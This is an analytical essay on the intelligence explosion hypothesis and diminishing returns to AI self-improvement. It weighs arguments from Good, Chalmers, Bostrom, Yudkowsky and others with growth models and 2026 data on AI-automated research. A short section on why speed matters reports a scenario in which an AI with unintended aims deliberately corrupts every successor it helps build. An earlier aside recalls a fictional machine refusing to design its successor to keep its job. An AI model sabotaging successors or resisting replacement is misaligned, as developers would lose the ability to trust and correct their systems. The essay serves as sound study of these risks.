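# The intelligence explosion hypothesis and diminishing returns to AI self-improvement

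## What an intelligence explosion is, and the opposing view

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical event in which AI systems design better AI systems, which design better ones in turn, until AI far exceeds human ability within a short time. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the British mathematician I. J. Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Good argued that because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design even better machines, and an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, leaving human intelligence far behind. He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

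Good also guessed at the cost of an ultraintelligent machine. The computing pioneer B. V. Bowden had remarked on television that there was no point in building a machine with a man's intelligence, since it is easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good replied that if engineers could build a machine of ordinary human intelligence, it was fairly probable that they could build an ultraintelligent one for double the cost. His guess assumes steep returns, because doubling the spending would be enough to go from ordinary to superhuman intelligence.

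The opposing view is that each redesign, and each added unit of computing power, yields a smaller gain than the last, so the self-improvement loop slows down or never provides more than modest help. People who hold this view may still expect AI to advance quickly. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), the futurist Ramez Naam expects extremely fast progress by the standards of nearly any other technology, but calculates that the loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. The AI company Anthropic, in *When AI builds itself* (2026), lists a stall as one of three possible futures, with today's steep curves flattening into an S-shape. Anthropic thinks this unlikely because no capability it can measure has begun to level off.

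### How a language model is made and run

The AI systems in question are mostly large language models. A large language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with a vast number of adjustable values called parameters. It takes in text and gives a probability for each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Developers first pretrain the model using a program that feeds it enormous amounts of text, compares its predictions with the actual next token, and adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. In post-training, developers then show the model examples of good answers. Increasingly, they also give it mathematics or coding problems that a computer can mark, and strengthen whatever led to a correct solution. This last method, a form of reinforcement learning, eases a shortage of training text. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) note in *What if automating AI R&D triggers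 an intelligence explosion?* that the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress past 2028.

Running the finished model is called inference. Developers can wrap a model in software that lets it run code and use other tools, which turns it into an agent that can work through long tasks.

All of this takes compute, the amount of calculation available or used, measured in arithmetic operations. Training compute is used to make a model, inference compute to run it, and experimental compute to try out research ideas. Experimental compute is easy to underestimate. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that about 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went into final training runs and the other 90% into experiments.

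Better algorithms can substitute for more chips. Algorithmic efficiency measures how little training compute a developer needs to reach a given capability, so it doubles when the compute needed halves. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. By 2026, better algorithms had cut the training compute needed to match GPT-2's prediction error by a factor of 700, a doubling of efficiency roughly every nine months. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. If a company triples its chips while its researchers cut the compute needed to a third, its effective compute grows ninefold.

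Software research can also reduce the compute needed to run a model, which Chan and colleagues distinguish from reducing the compute needed to train one. A developer can use the first improvement to run more copies of the same AI researcher, and the second to train a better researcher on the same chips.

### The loop, and where it can weaken

AI systems do research work, such as writing code, running experiments and proposing what to try next. That research improves AI software, meaning the algorithms, the training data and the problems that models practise on. With better software, the same chips can produce a more capable model or run more copies of it. The new model then does research faster than its predecessor, and the cycle repeats. This cycle is called recursive self-improvement, whether or not it speeds up.

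Chan and colleagues estimate how large the artificial workforce could be. OpenAI has enough inference compute to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. On one benchmark of AI research tasks, models generated about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, roughly a researcher's working day. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 20 million researchers, and allowing for a tenfold error either way gives a range of 2 million to 200 million. Leading AI companies employ thousands of human researchers. The estimate assumes that the AI works at expert level, that it costs no more to run than present models, and that every token goes to research, leaving none for customers.

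Similar feedback loops exist in hardware, where AI can help design chips, and in funding, where better AI earns revenue that buys more chips. Both loops take years because they involve factories and construction, whereas a company can use an improved model for research almost immediately. Much of the recent literature therefore focuses on a software intelligence explosion, which would be driven by better software alone while the stock of chips stayed fixed.

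The loop can weaken at every step. If AI cannot do some part of the research, the people who do that part set the pace. This has already happened in a mild form at Anthropic, where human review of code became the bottleneck as its model Claude produced more and more of it. The research itself may yield less, because researchers find the easy ideas first or lack the compute to test the ones they have. Better software may then raise capability only a little, because good data is scarce or little room for improvement remains. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a kernel, the low-level code that performs a calculation on a chip. A kernel that already runs at 50% efficiency can improve at most twofold. Each cycle also takes time, because a training run can last three months or more, however brilliant the researchers are.

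In the model Cunningham and colleagues use, the strength of the feedback loop is the product of the strengths of its links. If one link falls to a tenth of its former strength, the whole loop also becomes a tenth as strong, however strong the other links are.

### Four claims that people run together

Much of the confusion in this debate comes from treating these as one claim:

1. AI helps to build better AI.
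2. AI does all of the research that goes into better AI.
3. Progress keeps accelerating with no added people or chips.
4. Capability heads for infinity at some finite date.

Researchers also define the key terms differently, so two people can predict the same future and still disagree about whether an explosion is coming. Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) uses "recursive self-improvement" even for loops in which humans do nearly all the work or the gains soon fizzle out. Anthropic reserves the phrase for an AI that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy. Cunningham and colleagues use "intelligence explosion" to mean capability reaching infinity in finite time, while Chan and colleagues use it to mean years of advances compressed into months or less.

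Nobody now seriously disputes that AI helps to build AI. As of May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code that Anthropic was merging into its codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. This doesn't imply full automation, because writing code is only part of research, and Anthropic's staff still decided which problems mattered and which results to trust. By a broader company measure, which Chan and colleagues cite, AI completed 26% of R&D work with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March. That very fast rise may well continue, but researchers will have to observe whether it does rather than infer it from AI's usefulness. Computer chips, for example, have long helped engineers to design better chips without replacing the engineers.

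Even if AI takes over all the research, progress won't necessarily accelerate, and on this point Cunningham and colleagues disagree with Good's "unquestionably". Imagine a fully automated laboratory with a fixed stock of chips, in which each round of redesign doubles the efficiency of the software and so doubles the number of AI researchers. Suppose the first round takes a year. If each doubling requires three times as much work as the last, the doubled workforce needs eighteen months for the second round and the third takes twenty-seven, so progress slows. If each doubling requires only one and a half times as much work as the last, the second round takes nine months and the third a little under seven, so progress accelerates. Good shows that the machine can design a better machine, but he doesn't address how much harder the next design will be.

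(Acceleration doesn't strictly require full automation, either. A fixed staff of humans who only set directions could in principle preside over accelerating progress, at least until their own work became the constraint.)

The accelerating laboratory's rounds take twelve months, then nine, then six and three quarters, and so on. Continued forever, they add up to forty-eight months, so on paper the laboratory completes infinitely many doublings in four years. This would require rounds that last a day, then a second, then less. If no round can take under a month, efficiency ends up doubling monthly, or growing about four thousandfold a year, and is finite on every date. Ord considers it highly unlikely that anyone could make the rounds arbitrarily short, and concludes that the default case is growth that accelerates without becoming infinite in a finite time.

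Acceleration can also stop early. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", in which AI rapidly improves the parts of the software it is good at improving until the remaining parts limit further progress. They add that AI might quickly get better at optimising algorithms without improving nearly as fast at the broader tasks that determine its economic value. So although acceleration without added inputs is necessary for a software intelligence explosion, as Chan and colleagues say, it isn't sufficient. It must also last long enough, and extend to enough tasks, to take AI far past human ability.

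### Why "exponential" misleads

Exponential growth is growth by a constant percentage, and on some measures AI progress has looked exponential for years. The evaluation organisation METR measures the length of tasks, in human working time, that a model can complete with 50% reliability. According to Anthropic, Claude Opus 3 could complete software tasks of about four minutes in March 2024, and two years later Claude Opus 4.6 could complete tasks of twelve hours. Optimists and sceptics can both accept this trend, but they disagree about whether the growth rate itself will keep rising because AI is doing the research.

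Growth in task length has already sped up once, from doubling about every seven months to doubling every four months by Anthropic's figure, or every three by that of Chan and colleagues. Other changes in the same period may explain part of what looks like the beginning of an explosion. The forum post *METR Time Horizons*, from early 2026, puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, against threefold before 2024, and predicts that growth will slow again once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of compute spending. If that is right, part of the speed-up came from a shift in spending that developers can make only once. Inputs were growing too. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that the stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year, and that staff at the leading laboratories grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025. AI assistance probably did contribute. METR estimated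 in November 2026 that Anthropic's benchmark scores had risen in one year as much as they previously would have in two, and credited AI with about 80% of the speed-up. Eryk Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, objects that Anthropic commissioned the report and redacted the most useful evidence. Even if the estimate is accurate, Anthropic was also adding people and chips throughout that year.

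The shape of a progress curve also depends on the units. Ord gives the example of chess programs, which have gained Elo points, the standard rating of playing strength, at a roughly steady rate. Some authors conclude that chess AI improves only linearly. But Elo is a logarithmic scale, on which every 400 points multiplies the odds of winning by ten, so the same programs have improved exponentially when measured in odds. General intelligence has no agreed scale, so a claim that returns to it are rising or diminishing means little without a stated measure. Algorithmic efficiency is easier to argue about because it can be measured in compute saved.

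### Why the speed matters

Ord gives several reasons why rapid self-improvement could be extremely dangerous. It would probably speed up AI capabilities more than safeguards such as technical safety research, deliberation inside the companies, and society's ability to understand and respond. Larger jumps between models would deprive people of the chance to learn from harm caused by moderately powerful systems. A single AI with aims its developers did not intend could deliberately corrupt every successor it helped build. A developer a few months ahead of its rivals would also have a much larger lead in capability, making a winner-take-all outcome more likely.

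The blogger Noah Smith, who published Naam's essay and calls himself agnostic about it, doubts that the dispute matters much in practice. He argues that AI is already superhuman in many respects and will look godlike by 2040 whether or not it explodes in 2027. Smith seems right about where AI will end up, so sceptics of the explosion have no reason to be relaxed about AI. But most of Ord's reasons concern how much time people have before then. If they have until 2040, they can study many flawed intermediate systems and fix the flaws, whereas if the same advances arrived within a single year, they might get to study only one or two.

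## The argument from a machine that can design better machines

Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, had already written that an explosion would "clearly" occur once a machine was good enough to design a better one. His 1965 paper gives the reasoning in two sentences. Written out in full, the argument needs five steps:

1. People will build a machine that surpasses every human at every intellectual activity.
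2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So the machine can design a better machine than people can, and therefore a better one than itself.
4. Each new machine can improve on itself by at least as large a step as its designer managed.
5. So after enough steps, machines are far more intelligent than people.

Step 3 follows from steps 1 and 2. People designed the machine, so a machine that is better at design than they are can design a better one. Good never states step 4, and without it his argument establishes only an endless series of better machines, whose intelligence might never rise very far. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, gives the example of a 10% gain in intelligence that leads to a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Every machine in that series is smarter than its designer, but none is more than about 21% smarter than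 the system that started the series. If each generation gained 10% instead, intelligence would pass a hundred times its starting level in 49 generations.

In *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), Chalmers repeats a schoolteacher's parody that makes the gap in the argument easy to see. A superteacher is someone whom we teach to surpass all existing teachers. Teaching teachers is a kind of teaching, so a superteacher could train even better teachers, and there would be a teaching explosion. Hardly anyone believes this, because a teacher who is 10% better doesn't reliably turn out pupils who are 10% better at teaching, and the pupils' brains have limits anyway. The argument about AI has the same form, so if AI design is different, the difference has to come from facts about AI design.

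### Does a smarter designer make a proportionately smarter machine?

Chalmers's own version has three premises. There will be human-level AI within centuries; within decades of that, there will be AI smarter than the smartest human; and within further decades there will be AI as far beyond the smartest human as that human is beyond a mouse. Each premise carries the proviso that no "defeater" intervenes, such as a war, a ban, or a lack of interest in building the next machine. (Good had considered a science-fiction machine that refused to design its successor because it didn't want to lose its job. He thought it could still improve itself gradually by acquiring new equipment.)

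Chalmers's argument that human-level AI would lead to something smarter assumes that engineers can extend the method used to build it, and this assumption has held up well. Machine learning meets this condition because people can improve a learning algorithm or train it for longer, whereas copying a human brain more accurately wouldn't make the copy smarter than the original.

The last premise needs more support. Chalmers defends it with the claim that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems, which he calls the proportionality thesis. If the thesis is true, the premise follows by mathematical induction. When the computer scientist Drew McDermott objected that a series of shrinking gains reaches a limit, Chalmers replied that his definitions already require every gain to be at least a fixed size. That is a fair answer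 to the charge that the proof is invalid, but it leaves the thesis itself unsupported.

His positive evidence is brief. Even among humans, he writes, a relatively small difference in design ability, such as that between Alan Turing and an average person, seems to have made the difference between a computer and nothing of importance. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), David Thorstad points out that this is a single observation from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. Nobody denies that returns can be high at the start of a field. Thorstad also points out that the argument shifts from intelligence to design ability. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was without being able to design a computer, and Turing's machines couldn't design anything. Both objections seem right, and the example shows at most that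 design talent sometimes matters enormously.

Proportionality doesn't follow from the meaning of "intelligence" either. Chalmers concedes that if the argument works on one scale of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on some other. If each machine doubles its designer's score on one scale, it gains only a fixed number of points on a logarithmic scale like Elo, so the percentage gains shrink. Chalmers's best answer is to replace general intelligence with some narrower ability, such as programming, that increases the power to create systems with more of that ability. Programming ability would then explode, and other abilities would follow to the extent that they depend on it. Proportionality also needs to hold only for enough generations to produce machines far more capable than people.

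This weaker thesis is quite plausible, but it is still an empirical claim. In the 2012 reply, Chalmers says he has no knockdown argument and that his case may depend largely on proportionality. He was mildly disappointed that none of the 26 commentaries on his paper had focused on proportionality. To settle the question, researchers would have to observe several generations of AI, each doing most of the work on the next, and check whether the gains held up.

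### Improvement as effort divided by difficulty

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), tries to make room for diminishing returns instead of assuming them away. His formula is

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance.

Optimisation power is the amount of design effort, weighted by its quality. Recalcitrance is how much of that effort it takes to raise intelligence by one unit. If the AI supplies effort in proportion to its intelligence I, and recalcitrance is constant, then the rate of improvement is proportional to I. Intelligence therefore grows exponentially, which may be fast or slow. To get faster than exponential growth, Bostrom supposes that recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises, in proportion to 1/I. The rate of improvement is then proportional to I², and growth is hyperbolic, meaning that intelligence would reach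 infinity at a finite date.

Bostrom also includes a constant human effort c, so the full equation is dI/dt = (c + I) × I. If human effort alone would double the system's intelligence every 18 months, then intelligence doubles within 7.5 months of the point when the machine contributes as much as people do. It grows a thousandfold in just under 18 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

The formula can't predict the rate of improvement until someone estimates effort and recalcitrance independently. Recalcitrance is defined as effort per unit of improvement, so effort divided by recalcitrance equals the rate of improvement whether progress is fast or slow. The formula is still useful because it separates how much work AI will do from how hard that work will be.

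Bostrom estimates that if computing systems have doubled in capacity every 18 months under roughly constant effort, recalcitrance must have been falling as 1/I. That doubling rate is broadly in line with Moore's law (the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip) plus software advances. Thorstad objects that the effort was far from constant, since economists estimate that the research needed to sustain Moore's law rose eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. He adds that capacity isn't the same as intelligence. Transistor counts grew about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

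The first of these corrections weakens the argument less than Thorstad suggests. At one doubling every two years, an eighteenfold rise over 43 years means that each doubling took roughly 15% more research than the one before. If each doubling of capacity also raised the output of the machines doing the research by more than 15%, the doublings would still come faster, leaving aside the time it takes to build factories. Bostrom's equation assumes that output rises by 100%. The threat to his conclusion therefore comes from the gap between capacity and intelligence. His conclusion depends on how much extra research a doubling of capacity provides, which transistor counts don't measure.

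Bostrom's other reasons for expecting low recalcitrance are mostly scenarios. In one, a single software insight might be all that is missing. Thorstad says this restates the hope it is meant to support. In another, an AI might improve suddenly by absorbing a vast library. Developers have since tried something close to this by training models on a large part of the text on the internet. The models became much more capable, but over several years and with far more compute.

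### How much room there is between a fizzle and an explosion

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reached a similar conclusion without estimating anything. In *Hard Takeoff* (2008), he compares an AI that rewrites its own algorithms to an investor who uses the interest from a bond to buy more bonds. If the investor spends the interest, total income grows linearly, but if he reinvests it, his money compounds. The AI also becomes better at improving itself. Yudkowsky argues that this loop should either peter out or "go FOOM", his term for an explosion. A gentle rise would require "an exactly right law of diminishing returns", which he thinks very unlikely.

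Yudkowsky wrote the post during his late 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson. One reader noticed that the post's compound-interest equation doesn't support its conclusion, because money can compound at 2% a year or 2,000%, and the equation holds for both. In the comments, Yudkowsky restated his claim more modestly, saying that AI will probably not improve at a speed that suits human beings. He thinks such speeds are rare for the same reason that comfortable temperatures are rare in the universe.

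Yudkowsky developed the idea in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) with the example of the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team ran in Chicago in December 1942. He says he intends it as a simple starting case, not an argument by analogy. Each neutron could split a uranium atom and release more neutrons, and k is the average number of new neutrons each one led to. The chain reaction dies away if k is below 1 and grows if k is above 1. Yudkowsky describes three possibilities for self-improving AI. It could fizzle, with exponentially more computing bringing only linear gains, as the computer scientist Edward Felten has also argued. It could undergo "combustion", with k slightly above 1, rather like the world economy. Or it could explode, with k well above 1.

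The reactor analogy leaves more room between a fizzle and an explosion than Yudkowsky's slogan allows. As Fermi's team pulled out the control rod in stages, the neutron level rose and settled at a new, higher value each time. When k is below 1, a chain reaction multiplies each outside input by 1/(1 − k) before dying away, which is a factor of 2 at k = 0.5 and 10 at k = 0.9. So an AI self-improvement loop too weak to sustain itself could still multiply the work of human researchers several times over, for as long as they kept working.

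Growth can be slow even when k is above 1. Fermi's reactor ran at k = 1.0006 and doubled its output every two minutes, because a small fraction of the neutrons emerged late. Had all of them emerged at once, Yudkowsky notes, the output would have doubled every tenth of a second. In AI, the corresponding delay is the time needed to train and test a new model. If each round takes three months and improves efficiency by 20%, efficiency roughly doubles in a year, which is no faster than algorithmic efficiency has already been improving for years.

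Yudkowsky has a better argument, which is that steady exponential growth would require a coincidence. Suppose human engineers double the speed of computers every 18 months. If the engineers themselves ran on those computers, each doubling would take half as long as the one before, and the infinite series would end after 36 months. He doesn't believe this would literally happen. But for growth to stay exponential, the difficulty of the work would have to increase at exactly the rate at which the engineers speed up, and he sees no reason why it should. When he put this to the futurist Ray Kurzweil, Kurzweil seemed to suggest on the spot that it might.

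I find no good reply to this as an argument against steady exponential growth. But it doesn't rule out growth that gradually slows, which can continue for a very long time before it looks flat. The world economy also reinvests its output, yet it has grown roughly exponentially. Yudkowsky answers that people could never reinvest their gains in bigger or faster brains, whereas an AI can. This difference should make the AI loop stronger than the economic one, by an amount that depends on how quickly the work gets harder.

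Yudkowsky also argues from evolution. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* didn't take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so better brains didn't require exponentially more evolutionary work. But natural selection acted from outside and didn't improve as the brains did, so this is evidence about how hard it is to produce the next brain, not about the whole loop of self-improvement. Yudkowsky lists many historical cases in which returns were exponential, linear or worse, and concludes that no single law covers them. He proposes that researchers instead model the causes, namely how much capability a given amount of computing or programmers' time has produced.

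Events since 2008 haven't settled the question. A reader objected at the time that AI would at first improve on a human timescale, because people would do the work and build the parts. That has been true so far, and AI has been taking over research tasks gradually, over several years. But Yudkowsky expected the real explosion only once AI could do AI theory as human researchers do, so gradual progress before that point doesn't refute him. Measuring k, whether it is rising, and how long each round takes would help settle the question.

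### Thorstad's reasons to expect a slowdown

Thorstad makes five objections to a demanding version of the hypothesis, in which accelerating growth continues until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person.

**Extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence.** Accelerating growth is common, but it usually stops. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a model published in 1960 projected that it would become infinite in 2026. Demographers now expect it to level off at about 11 billion. This example is a good warning against extrapolation but a weaker reason to think an intelligence explosion improbable, because steady progress would also be surprising if the number and speed of the researchers kept rising. Thorstad called the growth assumptions "scientifically implausible" in the 2022 working paper, but calls them undersupported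 in the published version. The second description is fair, given the arguments of Good, Chalmers and Bostrom.

Good ideas become harder to find because researchers find the easy ones first. In the United States, each billion dollars of research (adjusted for inflation) produced more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one by the 2000s. Thorstad adds that using AI researchers won't remove this problem, since the remaining ideas are harder for any researcher to find. That is true, but each discovery also enlarges the AI workforce. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) accepts that returns diminish and argues that this feedback could still outweigh them. The objection therefore can't succeed without a numerical comparison of how fast ideas get harder to find and how fast the automated workforce grows.

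A single bottleneck can limit how much research speeds up, just as it can with an algorithm. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of a process without limit but can't speed up the rest, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster. That would still be dramatic, since a decade of progress would fit into one year. If AI learned to do nine-tenths of the remaining tenth as well, the limit would rise to a hundred times. Evidence about this has to come from inside laboratories, where someone can measure which parts of a project still wait for people, chips or training runs.

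**Physical limits.** The transistors in the best circuits are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and dense chips are difficult to power and cool. Thorstad infers that any route to better AI will meet similar limits. Nearly everyone agrees that limits exist, but they disagree about how far away they are. Chalmers thinks it would be surprising if evolution had stopped close to the maximum possible intelligence. Yudkowsky points out that nerve signals travel at less than a millionth of the speed of light. The end of Moore's law would do little to stop a software intelligence explosion.

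**Intelligence grows more slowly than computing power.** Thorstad cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling, in which exponentially more computing brought only linear gains in performance. If intelligence behaves like this, exponential growth in intelligence would require computing power to grow faster than exponentially. Part of the effect comes from the choice of scale, as in Ord's example of chess ratings. The best reply is that the loop doesn't require each machine to be smarter in proportion to its computing power, because a laboratory can also run more machines or run them faster. Chalmers falls back on this argument. He says a system that did in one second what the Manhattan Project did in five years would be close to superintelligent in its effects, even if no individual part of it was cleverer than a human genius. But extra researchers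 may not be useful if they all have to share the same chips for their experiments.

### Intelligence and its surroundings

François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the Keras programming library, doubts the view of intelligence behind all these formulas. In his essay *The implausibility of intelligence explosion* (2017), he argues that intelligence depends on a body, an environment and a culture as well as a brain. A child who grows up without human society doesn't become intelligent in the ordinary sense, and most people with exceptionally high IQs make no exceptional discoveries, because their circumstances limit them. Chollet compares improving the brain alone to speeding up a factory's conveyor belt and changing nothing else. He also argues that no single human brain has ever designed something smarter than itself, and that civilisation does this designing over many generations.

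Chalmers had already replied to critics who made similar points about embodiment and culture, arguing that if AI needs these things, its builders can supply them. They have supplied a good deal, since the training text records much of human culture and agents can run their own experiments. For AI research, the environment an AI needs is largely code, data and chips. Chollet is probably right that a brilliant AI with no means of testing its ideas would achieve little, but in this field his general point about intelligence becomes a question of how much compute is available for experiments.

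His second argument is historical. He says that science is already a self-improving system, since discoveries lead to better instruments and methods, which lead to more discoveries. But it has progressed at a roughly steady pace while the number of scientists and their resources have grown exponentially. He thinks this is because problems get harder, new scientists need longer training, and communication between researchers becomes more of a burden. Yudkowsky also suspects that exponentially greater investment produces only constant annual progress in many fields, but he attributes this to social factors that dilute the average contribution.

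Progress across science as a whole is hard to measure, but suppose Chollet is right that it has been steady. Science has improved its instruments many times, while the brains using them have stayed much the same and new scientists have taken decades to raise and educate. Unlike a discovery in astronomy, which doesn't produce more astronomers, a discovery in AI can add AI researchers the same day.

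## How growth depends on returns and on the time each round takes

When a discovery adds researchers, the speed of progress depends on how much progress there has already been. Economists usually write this as

dA/dt = kA^p.

Here A is the AI's capability, or a measurable proxy for it such as algorithmic efficiency, and dA/dt is how fast A rises. The constant k scales that speed, and the growth exponent p determines how the speed changes as A grows. The exponent combines two effects: how much more research a better AI can do, and how much harder the next improvement is to find. At p = 0, a better AI improves no faster than a worse one. At p = 1, doubling A doubles the speed. At p = 2, which Bostrom's equation reduces to once AI does nearly all the work, doubling A quadruples the speed.

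Doubling times make the effect of p easy to see. Each doubling of A covers twice the distance of the one before it, at 2^p times the speed, so it takes 2^(1−p) times as long. At p = 0.5, each doubling takes 41% longer than the last. At p = 1.5, each takes 29% less time, and infinitely many of them fit within about 3.4 times the length of the first. If the first doubling takes a year, the equation gives these results:

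| p | Each doubling, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings (about a thousandfold) | Time to infinity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | twice as long | 1,023 years | never |
| 0.5 | 41% longer | 75 years | never |
| 0.9 | 7% longer | 14 years | never |
| 1 | the same | 10 years | never |
| 1.1 | 7% shorter | 7.5 years | 15 years |
| 1.5 | 29% shorter | 3.3 years | 3.4 years |
| 2 | half as long | just under 2 years | 2 years |

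The exponent p was about 0.4 for the imaginary laboratory whose rounds each took 50% longer than the last, and about 1.4 for the one whose rounds each took 25% less time. Growth with p just below 1 looks much like growth with p just above 1 for a long time. At p = 1.01, growth is faster than exponential but still takes about 145 years to reach infinity.

The constant k can matter as much as p. Suppose AI made every part of research ten times faster without changing p. The curve would keep its shape, but a decade of progress would fit into each year, and Ord thinks this would be enough to bring many of the dangers of an explosion. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) finds something similar in a more detailed model, where extra compute, money or researchers can speed up progress without changing whether the loop amplifies itself. So the speed of progress doesn't show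 whether p is above or below 1.

Even when p is known, calendar dates are sensitive to how the doubling time is defined. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with p = 1.39 and a doubling time of 4.5 months, intended as an illustration rather than a forecast. If 4.5 months is the length of the first actual doubling, the equation reaches infinity after 19 months. If it is the doubling time implied by the initial growth rate, the first doubling takes less than 4.5 months because growth speeds up along the way, and the equation reaches infinity after 16.65 months.

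### If designing AI is like playing chess

Chess programs gained Elo points at a nearly constant rate for more than thirty years, while their hardware and algorithms both improved exponentially. In January 2018, Felten asked on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy what would happen if machine design worked the same way. An AI's design ability would then rise only with the logarithm of its intelligence I, and the equation would become dI/dt = log I. After a time T, intelligence would have grown roughly as T log T. Between T = 10 and T = 1,000, T log T grows by a factor of 300, compared with 100 for a straight line and about 6 × 10^29 for something that doubles every ten units of time.

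Felten wrote that nobody can know for sure whether design is like chess, but as someone who had studied computational complexity, he found the similarity very plausible. He thought it was up to believers in an explosion to explain why design should be different. This is a fair reply to Good's claim that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion.

But the chess record shows only that exponentially more computing brings steady gains in Elo. Deriving dI/dt = log I from it also requires assuming that each added point of design skill adds the same amount to the speed of progress. If each point multiplies the speed by a constant instead, the logarithm ends up in an exponent and the equation turns back into dI/dt = I^p, with p unknown.

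Several readers similarly complained that Elo is a logarithmic scale. In Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018), Felten agreed that anyone can rescale a straight line into an exponential, but defended Elo as the natural measure because the US Chess Federation's skill classes are evenly spaced, 200 points apart. I doubt this supports his argument, because how a federation grades its players is unrelated to how many months of research a better designer saves.

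Chess also has a maximum level of play, because no player can do better than choose the best move every time. Felten cites an estimate that perfect play would rate about 3600, and the best programs of 2018 already rated between 3400 and 3500. Any further gain at that level has to come from removing rare mistakes. The comparison with AI would fail if AI design still had a lot of room for improvement.

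It would also fail if the feedback worked differently. A stronger chess program doesn't write the next one, so the chess record is direct evidence about only one link in a feedback loop, the effect of computing power on skill at a fixed task.

### If designing AI is a hard computational problem

In *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, Naam argues from computational complexity, the study of how fast the work of solving a problem grows with the problem's size. If the work of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence, doubling a designer's ability multiplies the intelligence it can design by only about 1.4. An AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could then design a successor 40% more intelligent than itself. Each later multiplier would be the square root of the one before, so the next two gains would be 19% and 9%, and all the gains together would at most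 double the first AI's intelligence. Naam concludes that there is no takeoff unless the difficulty rises linearly, or very nearly linearly, with intelligence.

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern, in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, objects that this gives every generation the same amount of computation. Diminishing returns to a fixed amount of computation needn't produce a ceiling if the AI can use more.

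Suppose reaching intelligence I takes a total of I² units of work, and each AI carries on from where its predecessor stopped, working at a rate proportional to I. Then dI/dt is constant, which is the case p = 0, so intelligence rises linearly and eventually passes every level. More generally, if the total work grows as I^c, then p = 2 − c. Naam's ceiling therefore disappears, but his condition for a takeoff still holds, because p reaches 1 only when c falls to 1.

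That result assumes a single AI. If the number of copies also rises in proportion to I, and their work adds up without waste, the rate of work is proportional to I² and p becomes 3 − c. The same square law then gives exponential growth. We can't determine which case applies from complexity theory, because it doesn't cover how many AIs will be working.

Gwern also points out that the most discouraging results in complexity theory usually concern exact answers in the worst case. Finding the shortest route through a list of cities, known as the travelling salesman problem, quickly becomes intractable as the list grows, but by 2007 researchers had found a route through 1,904,711 cities that was within 0.05% of the shortest possible length. Similarly, AI developers only need to find a better design, not the best possible one. Naam accepts that approximation helps, but notes that even the fastest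 approximate methods in computational chemistry take time that grows with the square of the problem's size.

His other example is Intel, which uses tens of thousands of people and probably millions of processor cores to design better processors. This loop helped drive Moore's law, but the time per doubling stayed roughly constant. Intel's history is good evidence that an organisation can improve its own tools for decades without accelerating, but weaker evidence about AI research, because faster processors did little to increase the number of engineers.

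### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

In the equation dA/dt = kA^p, anything faster than exponential growth is singular growth, meaning that it would reach infinity at a finite date if the equation held throughout. Ord points out that this is a peculiarity of using a power of A. Consider

dA/dt = A log A.

One way to get this equation is to extend Felten's example from one machine to many copies. Suppose better software raises each AI's skill only logarithmically, as in chess, but also lets the laboratory run proportionately more copies. The speed of progress is then the number of copies times the skill of each. Ord gets the same result from A researchers who learn a little from one another, so that each one's contribution rises with the logarithm of A.

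Under this equation, A squares itself at regular intervals. If it takes a year to go from 10 to 100, it takes another year to reach 10,000 and a third to reach 100 million. This is doubly exponential growth. Each doubling takes less time than the last, with the nth taking a time roughly proportional to 1/n. But the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so infinitely many doublings can't fit into a finite period.

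Ord's general test works the same way. Each small gain in A takes a time equal to its size divided by the current speed of growth. Growth is singular only if the sum of these times is finite as A goes to infinity. A growth speed of A log A just fails the test, while A^1.001 passes.

The futurist Ray Kurzweil preferred A log A because he found it hard to see how a finite world could yield infinite knowledge. In Princeton CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, Felten noted that growth can be faster than exponential without becoming infinite, but thought that virtually nothing in nature or human life grows faster than exponentially. The AI researcher Paul Christiano disagreed in the comments, pointing out that the population growth rate had risen over history from about 0.001% a year to 1%.

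Christiano was right about the past, though he also expected such growth to slow eventually. The 1960 population model that Thorstad uses as a warning predicted that the population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. Li and colleagues noted a month before that date that the population was still finite.

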